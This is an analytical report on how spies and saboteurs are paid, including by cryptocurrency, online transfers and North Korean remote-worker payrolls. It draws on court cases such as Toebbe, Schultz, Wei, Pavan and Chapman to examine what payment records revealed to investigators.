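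No audited figure seems to exist for the share of suspicious activity reports that investigators use. GAO's *Bank Secrecy Act* (2022) called on the Justice Department to improve its statistics on the subject. For currency transaction reports, GAO's figure of 5.4 per cent counts only searches through FinCEN's system. regreport.info's *Report recommends raising threshold for filing cash transaction reports* (2024) quotes a second finding, that in 2023 agencies accessed less than 3 per cent of all the reports filed since 2014. That figure includes access through agencies' own copies of the data.

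The tax agency's criminal investigators say they use Bank Secrecy Act filings in almost all their cases (Bramwell, 2026, *Bank Secrecy Act Filings Used in Almost All IRS-CI Investigations*). Most filings can still go unread, because a few thousand investigations can all draw on the database without using most of its contents. The figure also doesn't show how often a filing started a case, which is what matters for finding a spy whom nobody suspects.

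### Privacy and cost

Critics object that the system puts millions of innocent people's transactions in a government database without a warrant. A firm can't legally tell a customer that it has filed a suspicious activity report about them, so an innocent person can't correct a mistake. The Cato Institute calls this financial surveillance and argues that the published data do little to show that the system works. It also accuses FinCEN of breaking the law by withholding some of the figures needed to judge the system.

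Financial firms told auditors for an earlier GAO report, *Bank Secrecy Act*, that suspicious activity reports can take a lot of labour and that the firms seldom learn whether their reports were useful. GAO recommended that agencies give firms regular feedback.

The authorities reply that investigators lose evidence when firms don't report. FinCEN said Binance's missing reports had hampered efforts to stop ransomware gangs, terrorists and sellers of child abuse material. It also argued that Binance had gained an unfair advantage over exchanges that spent money on compliance. That argument answers the complaint about cost well, since a firm that checks identities will lose customers to one that doesn't. The authorities' reply is weaker on privacy, because the usefulness of reports on criminals doesn't justify collecting so many on everyone else.

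Raising the $10,000 threshold for cash would partly answer both objections. GAO calculated that adjusting it for inflation would have cut the number of currency transaction reports filed each year since 2014 by at least 90 per cent. But a higher threshold would lose some useful records. Adjusted for inflation, the threshold would have reached roughly $26,000 by 1985, so the Treasury would have had no record of Ames's two large cash deposits.

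### Payments the exchanges don't see

All these duties fall on businesses. If a source holds the keys to a wallet, no firm has to identify its owner or report what arrives there. EU rules partly close this gap by requiring exchanges to check, for transfers above €1,000 to or from a customer's own wallet, that the customer controls it. A source who spends the cryptocurrency directly on goods may never face this check.

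Cash desks, which swap cryptocurrency for banknotes, usually have the same legal duties as exchanges. But these duties are hard to enforce against services like those in Ukraine that the Brooklyn investigators often couldn't identify.

Private trades between two people are even harder to monitor. In the United States, someone who regularly buys and sells cryptocurrency for others as a business must register with FinCEN, but a person who makes an occasional sale does not have to. If a source sells USDT to an acquaintance for cash, the blockchain records the transfer but not the cash payment, and the source is left with money that is as hard to explain as Ames's was.

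An exchange may do everything required and still hold the wrong name if the account is under someone else's identity. North Korean remote workers, for example, have been paid through borrowed or rented identities. Binance's own staff sometimes encouraged customers to give false details. One corporate customer couldn't register its American manager because the form didn't accept the United States as his country. An employee suggested choosing the Cayman Islands and uploading his photograph and passport anyway. The passport would have contradicted the form, but the papers for a rented identity are genuine, so investigators may need login records, messages or the account holder's testimony to find out who received the money.

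## Insiders paid electronically since 2015

In March 2021 Jonathan Toebbe, a nuclear engineer with the US Navy, asked a man he took for a foreign official to pay him $100,000 in the privacy coin Monero. The man was an undercover FBI agent, and the bureau sent Toebbe the full sum over the summer. Like Toebbe, several American and Taiwanese insiders had authorised access to the secrets they were selling. Contacts linked to China paid them in cryptocurrency or by online transfer, usually much less than Toebbe received.

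### Toebbe and the FBI's Monero

On 1 April 2020, a week after the US government renewed his Top Secret clearance, Toebbe posted a package of Navy documents to a foreign government, with a letter asking it to forward them to its military intelligence agency. The NZ Herald reported that the country was Brazil and that its officials gave the letter to the FBI's attaché there. FBI agent Justin Van Tromp (2021), in *Criminal Complaint*, dates the handover to about 20 December 2020 and describes the correspondence that followed, in which an undercover agent posed as a representative of the foreign government and Toebbe signed himself "Alice".

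The agent offered to have a "trusted friend" in America deliver the payment, then suggested a dead drop. Toebbe objected that a physical payment would be hard to explain if anyone questioned him, a complaint Hanssen had also made to the KGB. He added that someone might have recorded the banknotes' serial numbers or hidden a tracking device with them. Toebbe knew that investigators could trace bitcoin, but he thought Monero gave both sides "excellent deniability". He supplied a new address for each payment.

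Toebbe also suspected his buyer might be an American agent, so he asked for a signal that only the foreign government could give. Over the Memorial Day weekend in 2021, the FBI placed a signal at a location in the Washington area associated with that government, which satisfied him. He later wrote that American agencies might pay $10,000 or $20,000 as bait but would never deliver $100,000 or more. He admitted that the payments he had received so far were exactly consistent with a trap, but went on to propose selling 51 packages of documents for $5 million in total.

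The FBI paid the first $10,000 on 10 June as a sign of good faith. (The U.S. Department of Justice's *Maryland Nuclear Engineer and his wife sentenced for Espionage-Related Offenses* dates the payment to 8 June, the day Toebbe supplied the address according to Van Tromp.) The FBI learned who "Alice" was from surveillance, not from this payment. On 26 June, agents watched Toebbe leave a memory card, hidden in half a peanut butter sandwich, at a dead drop in West Virginia. The FBI sent $20,000 two days later, and he emailed the password the next day. On 28 August he left another card in Virginia, received $70,000 that evening and sent the password the next morning.

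Monero's secrecy made little difference, because the FBI had sent the money itself and knew every date, amount and address. Van Tromp doesn't mention any attempt to trace where it went. The payments helped to prove that Toebbe was selling the documents, since he withheld each password until the money arrived. They also helped to connect him with "Alice". In a later letter, Toebbe wrote that he had put the address for the second payment on the first card. On the night of 27 August, agents saw him drive away from home, leaving his phone behind. During the 40 minutes he was out, "Alice" emailed to confirm the next drop and, apparently a minute later, sent an address for the $70,000.

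Toebbe and his wife Diana, who had appeared to act as his lookout, pleaded guilty in August 2022. He received 19 years and four months in prison, and she received 21 years and ten months. He had told his supposed handler that they had learned the warning signs of an insider threat in training and "made very sure not to display even a single one". If that was true of their spending, colleagues had no signs of affluence to report. The couple also had little time to spend the last payment, because the FBI arrested them six weeks after it was made.

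The U.S. Department of Justice accused two Chinese intelligence officers, one of whom allegedly paid an American law enforcement employee about $61,000 for confidential information about the prosecution of a Chinese company. Forkast, a cryptocurrency news site, reported that the employee was an FBI double agent and that the officer paid in bitcoin, first about $41,000 and then $20,000. The officer had called bitcoin "easy to handle and safe" and suggested changing it into cash at a gambling house. If the allegation is right, the FBI knew who had paid and why without analysing the blockchain. Both officers were still at large when Forkast reported the case.

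### Schultz's "car customization"

Korbein Schultz, a US Army sergeant and intelligence analyst, started with what looked like freelance work. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, shortly after he received his Top Secret clearance, someone claiming to represent a geopolitical consulting firm contacted him through an online work platform. The department's *Indictment* (2024) describes a first payment of $200 on 6 July 2022 for a draft paper on lessons the United States could draw from the war in Ukraine for defending Taiwan.

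The contact soon asked for documents that weren't public, and offered more for restricted ones. Those marked "controlled unclassified information", a label for sensitive material that isn't classified, usually earned $1,000 each. When the contact said that one document might be worth more if it was classified, Schultz replied, "I hope so! I need to get my other BMW back!"

The two discussed describing the transfers as payments for "car customization". The indictment calls them online transactions but doesn't name the payment service. Four of the later payments, such as one of $4,999.61, were 39 cents short of a round number, so the service probably deducted a fixed fee.

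Prosecutors listed the payments alongside Schultz's downloads from government computers:

| Documents downloaded | Next payment |
|---|---|
| About 23 on 16 August 2022 | $3,015 on 19 August |
| About 17 on 23 and 26 August | $3,500 on 7 September |
| About 9 on 5 October | $2,000 on 11 October |
| About 29 between 20 October and 19 November | $1,000 on 1 December |
| About 14 on 6 December | $5,000 on 27 December |
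| About 13 on 9 February and 3 March 2023 | $5,499.61 on 22 March |
| About 28 on 2 May | $3,999.61 on 2 June |
| About 40 on 9 and 14 June | $4,999.61 on 18 July |

These dates alone are weaker evidence than the match between Ames's deposits and his meetings, because Schultz downloaded documents so often that a payment on almost any date would have followed a download within a few weeks. The last payment prosecutors list, $4,500 on 24 October 2023, came more than four months after the last download they mention.

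The messages made the connection much stronger. On 4 August 2022, for example, the contact told Schultz how much he would receive for the documents he had sent, and $1,768 arrived four days later. The messages may also explain the small payment on 1 December, since in November the contact had complained that material from a fellow soldier, whom Schultz was trying to recruit, was "too simple".

The 13 dated payments add up to $39,379. Prosecutors alleged about 14 payments totalling about $42,000, so the list probably leaves out one of roughly $2,600. Schultz sent at least 92 sensitive documents, for an average of about $460 each.

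Prosecutors used the total to support a bribery charge. Someone can commit espionage without being paid, but a bribery conviction requires proof that an official accepted something of value in return for breaching a duty. Prosecutors don't have to prove that the money came from a foreign state, which helped here because the contact claimed to be a private consultant. Tax charges had given prosecutors a similar advantage against Whitworth. Schultz pleaded guilty in August 2024 to bribery, conspiracy to pass on defence information and illegal exports. The court sentenced him to seven years in prison.

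### Wei's handwritten receipts

In August 2023, Schultz and his contact discussed the arrests of two American sailors accused of passing information to China. The contact advised more caution, but Schultz took another payment two months later. The U.S. Department of Justice had announced the sailors' arrests together. One of them was Jinchao Wei, a machinist's mate on the assault ship *Essex* in San Diego.

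A Chinese intelligence officer had approached Wei on social media in February 2022, posing as a naval enthusiast who worked for a state shipbuilder. Eight days later, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Navy Sailor Sentenced to More Than 16 Years for Spying*, Wei told a friend in the Navy that the man would pay him $500 and that this was obviously espionage. The friend suggested deleting the contact. Instead, Wei moved the conversation to another encrypted app the next day and began spying.

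A U.S. Navy sailor received more than $12,000 over 18 months, or about $670 a month. The largest payment prosecutors described when they charged him was $5,000 for about 30 technical manuals he sent in June 2022 (U.S. Department of Justice, *U.S. Navy Sailor Arrested and Charged with Espionage*, 2023). He later sent about 30 more.

The officer paid Wei through what prosecutors called "an online payment method". The jury saw receipts that Wei had written by hand, photographed and sent to the officer in order to be paid. The officer may have needed them for his own accounts. Wei and the officer used several encrypted apps and deleted messages and accounts, but prosecutors still had receipts, messages and audio recordings to show what the money was for.

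In his interview after the arrest, Wei admitted that the officer had paid him thousands of dollars for the manuals. A jury convicted him in August 2025 on six counts, including espionage, and acquitted him of naturalization fraud. In January 2026 the court sentenced him to 200 months in prison.

Neither Schultz's indictment nor the announcements about the two cases explain how investigators first identified the men. Either investigation might have started with a suspicious payment, a tip, an unusual download or an intelligence source that the government wants to protect.

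### Taiwanese insiders

Taiwanese courts have also handled cases with smaller payments. Taiwan News reported the conviction of an insider surnamed Lee, who photographed state and military secrets with his phone. Over nearly 22 months, until July 2024, he sent them through messaging apps to a contact called "Tony" and received 18,522 USDT, worth about NT$576,000. The judges found that he spied because his family needed money. He confessed and gave up all the money he had received, and the court sentenced him to at least seven years in prison.

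A former army sergeant surnamed Sun received a longer sentence, 12 years, for much less money. Focus Taiwan's *Former Army sergeant gets 12 years in prison for leaking military secrets* reports that he was in debt when three people on Telegram persuaded him to leak classified material for cash or cryptocurrency. He sent material eight times and received NT$67,770 (US$2,096), about US$260 each time. The High Court found him guilty in April 2026 of accepting bribes and disclosing military documents.

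Ma and Hiciano's *Two Military Personnel Charged With Spying in Return for Crypto* describes a third case, in which prosecutors accused another indebted former sergeant of recruiting a serving officer to hand over training materials. The prosecutors put the payment at about US$2,500 in cryptocurrency.

Sponsors seem to judge each delivery before deciding what to pay, as Schultz's contact did. Focus Taiwan's *Former Navy serviceman sentenced for leaking military information* describes a sailor surnamed Tsai who first received NT$8,000. Later that month he sent the manual for a missile launcher vehicle. His contact decided it had intelligence value, and Tsai received another NT$30,000.

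An intermediary can keep the sponsor's name out of a soldier's bank records. The Taiwan Ministry of Justice alleges that a television reporter surnamed Lin supplied his bank accounts and his accounts at the cryptocurrency exchanges Binance and OKX to pass bribes to military personnel from 2023. Binance was checking customers' identities by then. If the allegation is correct, investigators who traced a bribe to Lin's Binance account could have learned his name, and he could have told them who sent the money.

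### Small sums and exact dates

| Person | Amount | Channel | What first exposed the person | What the payment evidence showed |
|---|---:|---|---|---|
| Jonathan Toebbe | $100,000 from the FBI | Monero | A foreign government gave his package to the FBI | He released passwords in return for money |
| Korbein Schultz | About $42,000 | Online transfers labelled "car customization" | Not disclosed | He took bribes, most of them soon after downloading documents |
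| Jinchao Wei | More than $12,000 | An online payment method | Not disclosed | He billed his handler for information |
| Lee | 18,522 USDT | Stablecoin | Unclear | The total he received in bribes |
| Sun | US$2,096 | Offered cash or cryptocurrency | Unclear | He accepted bribes for classified material |
| Former sergeant and serving officer (charged) | About US$2,500 | Cryptocurrency | Unclear | Prosecutors allege payment for training materials |

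Payments of a few thousand dollars are too small to buy a house or a Jaguar. Sun's income from spying was probably too small for the net worth method to detect. Wei received about $8,000 a year, which he could easily have spent on rent or debts without changing how he lived. Schultz received roughly $2,600 a month, which could have visibly changed how a sergeant lived, and he was evidently thinking of buying a car.

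Electronic payments help prosecutors more than they help spy-catchers looking for unexplained affluence. Cash doesn't show when it was received, so investigators had to infer when Ames was paid from when he went to the bank. An online transfer normally has an exact time and amount, which investigators can compare with computer logs showing when the insider downloaded documents. Handlers who recruit and direct people online also tend to discuss tasks and prices in writing. In the Schultz and Wei cases, these messages showed what the money was for, which the transfers alone could not.

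Someone would have to notice the payments to find such an insider from them alone. None of these transfers was a cash deposit, so even a large one wouldn't have triggered a currency transaction report. Nine of Schultz's 13 dated payments met the $2,000 minimum for a suspicious activity report, if his payment service was under the same rule as an exchange. But the service would also have needed a reason to doubt that a soldier was earning the money by customising cars.

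## Saboteurs recruited online and paid in cryptocurrency

Korbein Schultz and Jinchao Wei had access to military documents, so their handlers had good reason to keep paying them. Since the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Russian intelligence services have also paid people in Europe who have no secrets to sell. Their tasks include painting slogans, photographing railways and setting fire to shops. Researchers call these recruits disposable agents, because the services recruit them online for one or a few tasks and lose little if they are arrested. European governments expelled many Russian diplomats and intelligence officers after the invasion, which left Russia with fewer trained people to do such work.

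### A price for each task

In January 2026 the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London think tank on defence and security, published *Responding to Russian Sabotage Financing*, a paper on how Russia pays these recruits. It draws on a November 2025 workshop in Warsaw, interviews with companies that trace cryptocurrency, and published sources. The paper doesn't name the workshop's participants, so some of its most interesting claims rest on the word of one unidentified person.

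Recruiters look for people mainly on Telegram, a messaging app, but also on Instagram and in gaming communities. When some participants posed as job-seekers, recruiters asked them for a copy of a passport or a few personal details, checked nothing, and sent a list of tasks to choose from.

In 2024, journalists posed as Valeri Ivanov, an invented 26-year-old Estonian. According to OCCRP's *'Make a Molotov Cocktail'* (2024), a recruiter asked about his military service and told him to send a video of himself practising with a petrol bomb. The recruiter said he would be paid in cryptocurrency after the mission. Nobody has linked the recruiter to an actual attack, but officials from four security agencies said the conversation closely resembled cases they had seen.

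The Insider's *Telegram recruiters seek saboteurs in EU countries, offering $3,000 for arson attacks* cites a count by Vot Tak, another Russian-language outlet, of more than 20 million recruitment advertisements in Telegram job chats in the first five months of 2026. Most promised an "easy side job", and the recruiters behind them mentioned arson only in private messages. *More of the Same. Russia's Crime-Terror Nexus* (2026), from the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism, a research institute in The Hague, also records some offers.

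| Task | Offer | Reported by |
|---|---:|---|
| Graffiti | A few dollars | RUSI |
| Video of vandalism at a British mosque | £100 | ICCT |
| Installing a camera | $400 | RUSI |
| Burning a NATO vehicle in Lithuania | $1,500 | The Insider |
| Burning a British police vehicle | £2,500 | ICCT |
| Burning a Ukrainian organisation's office in Riga | $3,000 | The Insider |
| Burning a tank or armoured vehicle | $10,000 | OCCRP |
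| Murder | Up to $10,000 | RUSI |

The $10,000 figure for a tank dates from 2024. In 2026 a recruiter suggested to Vot Tak a figure of $2,000 to $2,500 for the same thing. Prices may have fallen, but these were different recruiters, and a recruiter who doesn't intend to pay can offer any sum. Several workshop participants said that recruits often don't receive what they were promised, and some receive nothing. Recruiters often offer Ukrainians about a tenth of what they offer recruits in Western Europe.

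ICCT has identified 172 people involved in 151 incidents between February 2022 and February 2026, and found that money was their main motive. Even those who supported the Kremlin mostly accepted payment, usually several thousand euros. People who travelled to another country for a single job usually received a few hundred.

The institute also found that recruits often began with a simple task for very little money and moved on to larger ones, so investigators may have several payments to find before a serious attack. It found that about 90 per cent of recruits worked with at least one other person, so tracing one recruit's payment could lead to others.

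The sponsor also wants proof that the work was done. In Riga, a man set fire to railway equipment four times between October 2025 and January 2026, twice with an accomplice, according to Latvia's State Security Service, the VDD (2026). Videos of the fires were sent over Telegram to the person who had ordered the attacks. An intermediary already in prison had found the arsonist and coordinated the payment. Such videos can help prosecutors in the same way as Wei's handwritten receipts. But police linked the four fires by finding that the same man was involved in all of them, and the VDD doesn't mention tracing any payment.

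Sponsors sometimes send someone to check the results of an attack. In September 2024 a network working for the GRU tried twice to burn a Lithuanian company's equipment bound for Ukraine, and ICCT reports that it sent a Cuban citizen to assess the damage. Six foreigners went on trial in April 2026 over what appears to be the same plot. None admitted guilt, according to LRT's *Lithuanian court hears terrorism case over arson plot targeting Ukraine-bound equipment* (2026).

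### Laken Pavan's $600

Laken Pavan, a 17-year-old Canadian army reservist, flew to Moscow in April 2024 and went on to Russian-occupied Donetsk, where he hoped to enlist. Officers of the FSB, Russia's security service, detained and questioned him for several days. He later told Polish prosecutors that they had offered him Russian citizenship and an apartment if he worked for them, and threatened to kill him if he didn't. He was to travel around Europe taking photographs and eventually join the Ukrainian army, although he spoke no Ukrainian.

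*The Bitcoin trail revealing how Russia pressured a teen to spy* (Saito, Koper and colleagues, Reuters, 2025) reconstructs the case from more than 1,400 pages of Polish court documents. These include the teenager's messages with his handler, whom he knew only as "Slon", Russian for elephant.

Pavan said he received $2,000 in cash before he left Donetsk. By 20 May he was in a Copenhagen hostel and nearly out of money. He asked Slon for bitcoin, but complained that Denmark had no bitcoin cash machines and said it would be easier to change the money in Poland. Slon sent about $130 that day and more the next, and Pavan flew to Warsaw. RUSI says Poland reportedly has more than 200 desks where people can swap cryptocurrency for cash.

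Soon after he arrived, he was drunk and frightened, and he asked his hotel receptionist to call the police. He told the officers about the FSB. He pleaded guilty to helping Russian intelligence, and a court sentenced him to 20 months in prison in December 2024. The court documents contain no indication that he gave the Russians any sensitive information.

The bitcoin therefore played no part in catching him. But the documents contained the addresses, and Reuters asked two tracing firms, Global Ledger and Recoveris, to follow the payments backwards.

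| Going back from Pavan | What the tracing found |
|---|---|
| Pavan's wallet | Two payments, on 20 and 21 May 2024 |
| Two wallets he said were Slon's | Each received a similar amount before paying him |
| Two intermediary wallets | Each was funded from the same large wallet |
| A large wallet created in June 2022 | It had handled more than $600 million in three years |
| The large wallet's own sources | A mining pool and a company that provides wallets to businesses |

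Pavan's testimony partly supports this. He said that whenever he asked for money, Slon replied that his own account had to be topped up first, and the blockchain shows money arriving in Slon's wallets before it went to Pavan. Saito and colleagues put the two payments at more than $500, and Global Ledger's *Crypto Clues in the Teen Spy Case* puts them at about $600. The cash Pavan said he received in Donetsk was at least three times either figure, and it left no record on the blockchain.

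The $600 million is harder to interpret. Pavan's pay was roughly a millionth of it, and a wallet handling about $550,000 a day could belong to a broker or an exchange, with the FSB as only one of many customers. Global Ledger calls the wallet "FSB-linked" but acknowledges that it couldn't confirm who ran it. Recoveris noted that the connected wallets sent money during Moscow business hours, but so would any legitimate business in Moscow. Ago Ambur, a former head of Estonia's cybercrime bureau, told Reuters that such a pattern was like a knife found at a crime scene, which may be the type the suspect uses but without fingerprints "remains just a clue".

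### Why a mining pool hides the payer

The GRU officers charged in 2018 had used bitcoin they mined themselves. In a mining pool, by contrast, thousands of miners combine their computing power, and the pool receives the new bitcoin and pays each member a share. The blockchain shows the pool's payment, but not whose computers earned the money.

The pool, F2Pool in Pavan's case, may have account records that would help investigators. But even the account holder's name might not lead to the FSB, because a miner with no connection to Russian intelligence could have sold the bitcoin to a broker, who later sold it to someone acting for Slon.

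A third payment shows how easily tracing can cast suspicion on the wrong person. On 22 May, Pavan's wallet received about $74, labelled as coming from "Mom". Global Ledger found that the money had passed through more than 15 wallets and saw signs of "deliberate obfuscation". But Pavan had been asking his mother for money that month, and $74 was about 100 Canadian dollars. The firm also suggested a simpler explanation, that the sender had used a payment service that moves customers' money through shared wallets.

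The wallet also received money in June, while Pavan was in custody, from transactions that paid online drug markets too. Somebody later moved everything to another wallet. Pavan may not have been the only person with the keys, and an investigator with only the blockchain might have concluded that he was still active.

### One wallet and three saboteurs

The paper's second traced case may be more useful to police. A workshop participant from the tracing industry said that three saboteurs in Europe had each received around $1,000 in the stablecoin USDT from the same wallet. The wallet probably belonged to a broker in Ukraine who swapped cash for cryptocurrency. The participant attributed the case to the GRU.

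RUSI suggests that police could use such a wallet to identify saboteurs in real time. If they arrest one man and find on his phone the address that paid him, they can look up every other payment from that address without any clustering and watch for new ones. If a recipient then cashes out through an exchange, police may learn that person's name before he or she carries out a larger task.

A broker also has other customers, which makes the saboteurs harder to pick out. Suppose, for illustration, that the wallet made 3,000 payments in six months, 60 of them for around $1,000. Three of those went to the saboteurs, but the other 57 recipients might be refugees receiving money from relatives, or people who had sold a car. Police would need other evidence to identify the saboteurs, such as a recipient's trip to a town where there had been a fire. Still, they would have far fewer people to consider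 than if they started from all the small USDT payments in Europe.

The method also depends on finding the wallet early enough, but the authorities usually learn which wallets a handler uses only after an arrest, and a broker can change addresses with a few clicks. Tracing the money back to its source is even harder, because if the GRU's representative gave the broker banknotes, the blockchain can't show where they came from. The broker could describe the customer, but police would have to find him and persuade him to talk.

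The paper doesn't name the three saboteurs or say how they were discovered, so it is unclear whether the payments exposed any of them.

### A BMW for the Vilnius fire

Daniil Bardadim, a Ukrainian, was also 17 when he agreed at a secret meeting in Poland to burn and blow up shopping centres in Lithuania and Latvia. Euronews (2025) reported that he and another person were to receive €10,000 and a BMW. On 8 May 2024 the attackers left a timed device in the Vilnius IKEA, and it started a fire early the next morning. About ten people were in the building, but nobody was hurt.

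The two filmed the fire, sent the video and drove to Warsaw, where they collected a BMW 530, according to Lithuanian prosecutors quoted in LRT's *Vilnius Ikea fire linked to Russia, to be tried as terror act* (2025). The Insider's *Lithuania convicts 18-year old Ukrainian for IKEA arson ordered by Russian intelligence* reports that the promised payment never arrived. That probably refers to the cash, since RUSI says Bardadim received a used car but not the €10,000.

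The police arrested Bardadim four days after the fire, before his BMW could attract much attention. They had learned that he was back in Lithuania and stopped him on a bus to Riga, where he was going to carry out another attack. Officials didn't say who had told them. A teenager with a BMW and no obvious income is a good example of unexplained affluence, and investigators can trace a car through its registration papers and previous owner. In this case, the reward later helped to show why he had set the fire.

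Bardadim pleaded guilty. On 24 November 2025, a Vilnius court convicted him of offences including a terrorist act and an attempted one in the northern city of Šiauliai, and sentenced him to three years and four months in prison, according to LRT's *Man sentenced in Lithuania over attack on behalf of Russian intelligence* (2025). Euronews reported that the court found he had acted for the Russian security services.

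Several of the people who coordinated the fire are also suspected of organising the parcel bombs sent from Vilnius in July 2024. The bombs' organisers recruited people through Telegram and acquaintances and offered them cryptocurrency, according to a prosecutors' statement published by Lithuania's State Security Department (VSD). The same coordinators may therefore have paid one recruit with a car and others in cryptocurrency. Nothing in the statement indicates that the payments exposed anybody. Police examined a parcel that had failed to ignite, and investigators in several countries compared their evidence. Prosecutors have charged five people, who are presumed innocent.

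The organisers split the parcel plot into small jobs, such as carrying, hiding and activating the devices, and assigned these jobs to people who mostly didn't know each other. Arresting one courier might reveal little about the rest. A shared payment wallet would help investigators most in a case like this, because it could link people who had never met or exchanged a message.

### The Polish network of 2023

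In 2023 Polish authorities arrested a group accused of spying for Russia and trying to sabotage trains carrying weapons and aid to Ukraine. Officials told the Washington Post that Russia had recruited some of the group's members on Telegram, according to OCCRP. Sławomir Cenckiewicz, then the head of Poland's National Security Bureau, said in October 2025 that the network was run by the GRU and "to a high extent financed with cryptocurrency".

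Cenckiewicz's remarks, reported in *Russia Using Cryptocurrency to Fund Sabotage Operations Across EU* by the Ukrainian outlet UNITED24 Media, don't establish whether investigators found the group through the payments or discovered the payments after the arrests. He also gave no amounts or wallet addresses. He was arguing at the time for a bill to tighten cryptocurrency regulation, which President Nawrocki later vetoed, so he had a reason to stress cryptocurrency's role.

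### Easy to follow, hard to attribute

Cenckiewicz said that Russia pays in cryptocurrency to hide the trail from intelligence agencies. OCCRP's *In Ukraine, Contract Saboteurs Fuel Propaganda About a Pro-Moscow Resistance* (2026) quotes a RUSI expert who similarly said of sabotage inside Ukraine that small payments to loosely connected people leave "very little traceable structure".

The institute's own paper, by contrast, describes the payment chains as simple and generally unsophisticated, and says neither of its two traced cases involved mixers or privacy coins. The experts it consulted thought Russia chose cryptocurrency because it is quick and easy to use and because many services don't ask for identification.

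Much of this comes from tracing companies, which sell the service they are describing. Simple chains make their software look effective. Global Ledger instead describes Pavan's payments as "classic laundering tactics" of splitting and mixing money, which makes its expertise look necessary, and its article ends by inviting readers to hire the firm. ICIJ quotes a critic, Sanders, who collects criminals' wallet addresses himself and calls the industry "full of grifters and snake oil salesmen".

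The companies' commercial interest doesn't make their findings wrong. There is solid evidence for the path of Pavan's payments, since Reuters checked it and two competing firms traced the payments to the same large wallet. The claim that the money was laundered is weaker, because any business that pays many people from one account also splits large sums into small ones.

The two claims can both be true because they concern different parts of the trail. In these cases it was easy to follow the coins from one address to another, but hard to identify who owned the addresses at either end. The trail back toward the payer ended at a broker or a mining pool, and a recruit could exchange the coins at a cash desk that asked for no documents.

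Police have found it easier to catch recruits than the people who hire them. According to VSquare, an investigative outlet, police caught most of the people who set fire to a shopping centre, a warehouse and a hardware store in Warsaw in 2024. But journalists had to identify some of the coordinators and clients in Russia. Moscow denies any involvement.

### Closing the cash desks' gap

The second half of the RUSI paper proposes responses, many aimed at the point where cryptocurrency is exchanged for cash. To learn which wallet addresses a cash desk uses, investigators have to visit it in person, and one participant had counted 15 such services on one street in Toronto. The paper suggests that regulators could require these businesses to keep fixed or auditable addresses, and should enforce the identity checks that already apply to them.

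Fixed addresses would make a reused wallet much more useful to investigators, since their list would stay up to date. But a desk that ignores identification rules will probably ignore this one too, so the proposal would work best where regulators are willing to close desks that don't comply.

The paper also recommends that tracing companies and police share information through regular channels. The companies can see suspicious payments but don't know who was arrested, and police who know about the arrests may not recognise the wallet. Telegram could give investigators the wallet addresses linked to recruiters' accounts. In The Times' *Russia’s ‘disposable’ saboteurs spread chaos across Europe* (2026), Kinga Redlowska, one of the paper's three writers, contrasted fast payments with slow legal cooperation between countries. The institute proposes faster procedures for freezing wallets and obtaining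 exchange records abroad.

European countries have no shared legal definition of sabotage, so a court may treat a fire ordered by a foreign state as ordinary arson. That makes it harder for governments to use the powers they already have against terrorist financing in such cases. The paper recommends a definition that includes payments and logistics, which would let investigators examine the money from the start of a case.

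None of these measures would have stopped a handler from giving Pavan $2,000 in cash or Bardadim a car. For such cases, the most promising proposal may be a reward for people who report recruiters. Someone offered $400 by a stranger to install a camera might well prefer a smaller sum from the police, particularly if they know the stranger may never pay.

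## North Korean remote workers: a covert payroll traced

North Korea sends people abroad to earn money for the state, whereas Russia pays the saboteurs it recruits online. The North Koreans take remote technology jobs under other people's names and draw ordinary wages from companies that don't know who they have hired. The North Korean government keeps an estimated 85 to 90 per cent of the money, according to the FBI figures in Help Net Security's *FBI raids 40+ laptop farms helping North Korea pocket US tech salaries* (2026).

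A sponsor paying a spy usually tries to leave no record. In this scheme, investigators can easily document where the money started because the first payer is a legitimate employer with a payroll department, but they have difficulty finding out who received it.

### How a worker abroad draws an American salary

A worker, often in China or Russia, applies for a remote job using a stolen, borrowed or invented identity. The company sends a laptop to the American address on the application. A helper at that address connects the laptop to the internet and installs software that lets the worker control it from abroad, so the new employee seems to be working in Arizona or Texas. American officials call a house with many such machines a laptop farm.

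The security company CrowdStrike, which worked with the FBI on recent raids, says that without someone in the United States the workers couldn't receive the equipment, get past location checks or pass identity verification. Some helpers take part knowingly and others unknowingly, according to a Justice Department court filing.

The wages reach North Korea by one of two routes. Most employers pay dollars into a bank account, and someone must then send the money abroad or convert it into cryptocurrency. US Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Facilitators of DPRK IT Worker Fraud Targeting U.S. Businesses* describes a Vietnamese company director who converted about $2.5 million into cryptocurrency for North Koreans between mid-2023 and mid-2025. Cryptocurrency firms often pay in stablecoins, so the workers can skip that conversion.

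The FBI says the workers increasingly pay Americans to appear on camera, attend job interviews, verify false identities or lend their social media accounts, and that they look for people in financial difficulty. The scheme therefore includes a smaller flow of money from a state to local recruits, who in some ways resemble the people Russia finds on Telegram.

### Christina Chapman's laptops

Christina Chapman, a former waitress and massage therapist, began helping the workers after she received a LinkedIn message in March 2020, according to The Hacker News (2025), which cites the Wall Street Journal. She ran a laptop farm from her home in Litchfield Park, Arizona. The IRS's *Arizona woman sentenced for $17M information technology worker fraud scheme* (2025) reports that the farm helped North Koreans get jobs at 309 American companies, including an aerospace manufacturer, a car maker and one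 of the five largest television networks. The workers used the stolen identities of 68 Americans, and the scheme brought in more than $17 million.

Agents who searched the house in October 2023 found more than 90 laptops, with notes matching each to a company and an identity. Chapman had sent another 49 devices abroad, with several shipments going to a Chinese city on the North Korean border. She received some wages by direct deposit into her own accounts, received and forged payroll cheques in the stolen names, and transferred the proceeds to people overseas.

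Each type of record proved a different part of the scheme:

| Record | What it could show |
|---|---|
| Chapman's notes on the laptops | Which company employed which false identity |
| Payroll records and cheques | What each company paid, and in whose name |
| Chapman's bank accounts | That wages for different people went to her and then abroad |
| Tax and Social Security records | That real Americans had income they never received |
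| Shipments of laptops | That some of the people doing the work were near North Korea |

The tax records are almost the reverse of those in the Whitworth case. Whitworth spent money he hadn't declared, whereas here the authorities received reports of income in the names of people who never got the money. The workers used each stolen identity at four or five companies on average. If several of those jobs overlapped, the tax office would have had a record of one person earning several full-time salaries in the same year.

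None of the companies could have seen this alone, because each knew about only one laptop, one employee and one salary, and had no reason to think that another company's employee lived at the same address. The IRS announcement doesn't explain what first led agents to Chapman, so it is unclear whether anyone compared addresses across companies before the search.

Chapman pleaded guilty to aggravated identity theft, wire fraud conspiracy and money laundering conspiracy. In July 2025 Judge Randolph Moss, who had admitted the tracing evidence in the Bitcoin Fog case, sentenced her to 102 months in prison. He also ordered her to forfeit $284,555.92 that was to go to the North Koreans, and to pay $176,850, the amount she had charged for her help, according to Fortune (2025). Her fees came to about 1 per cent of the $17 million, or roughly $4,000 a month if she worked continuously from the LinkedIn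 message to the search.

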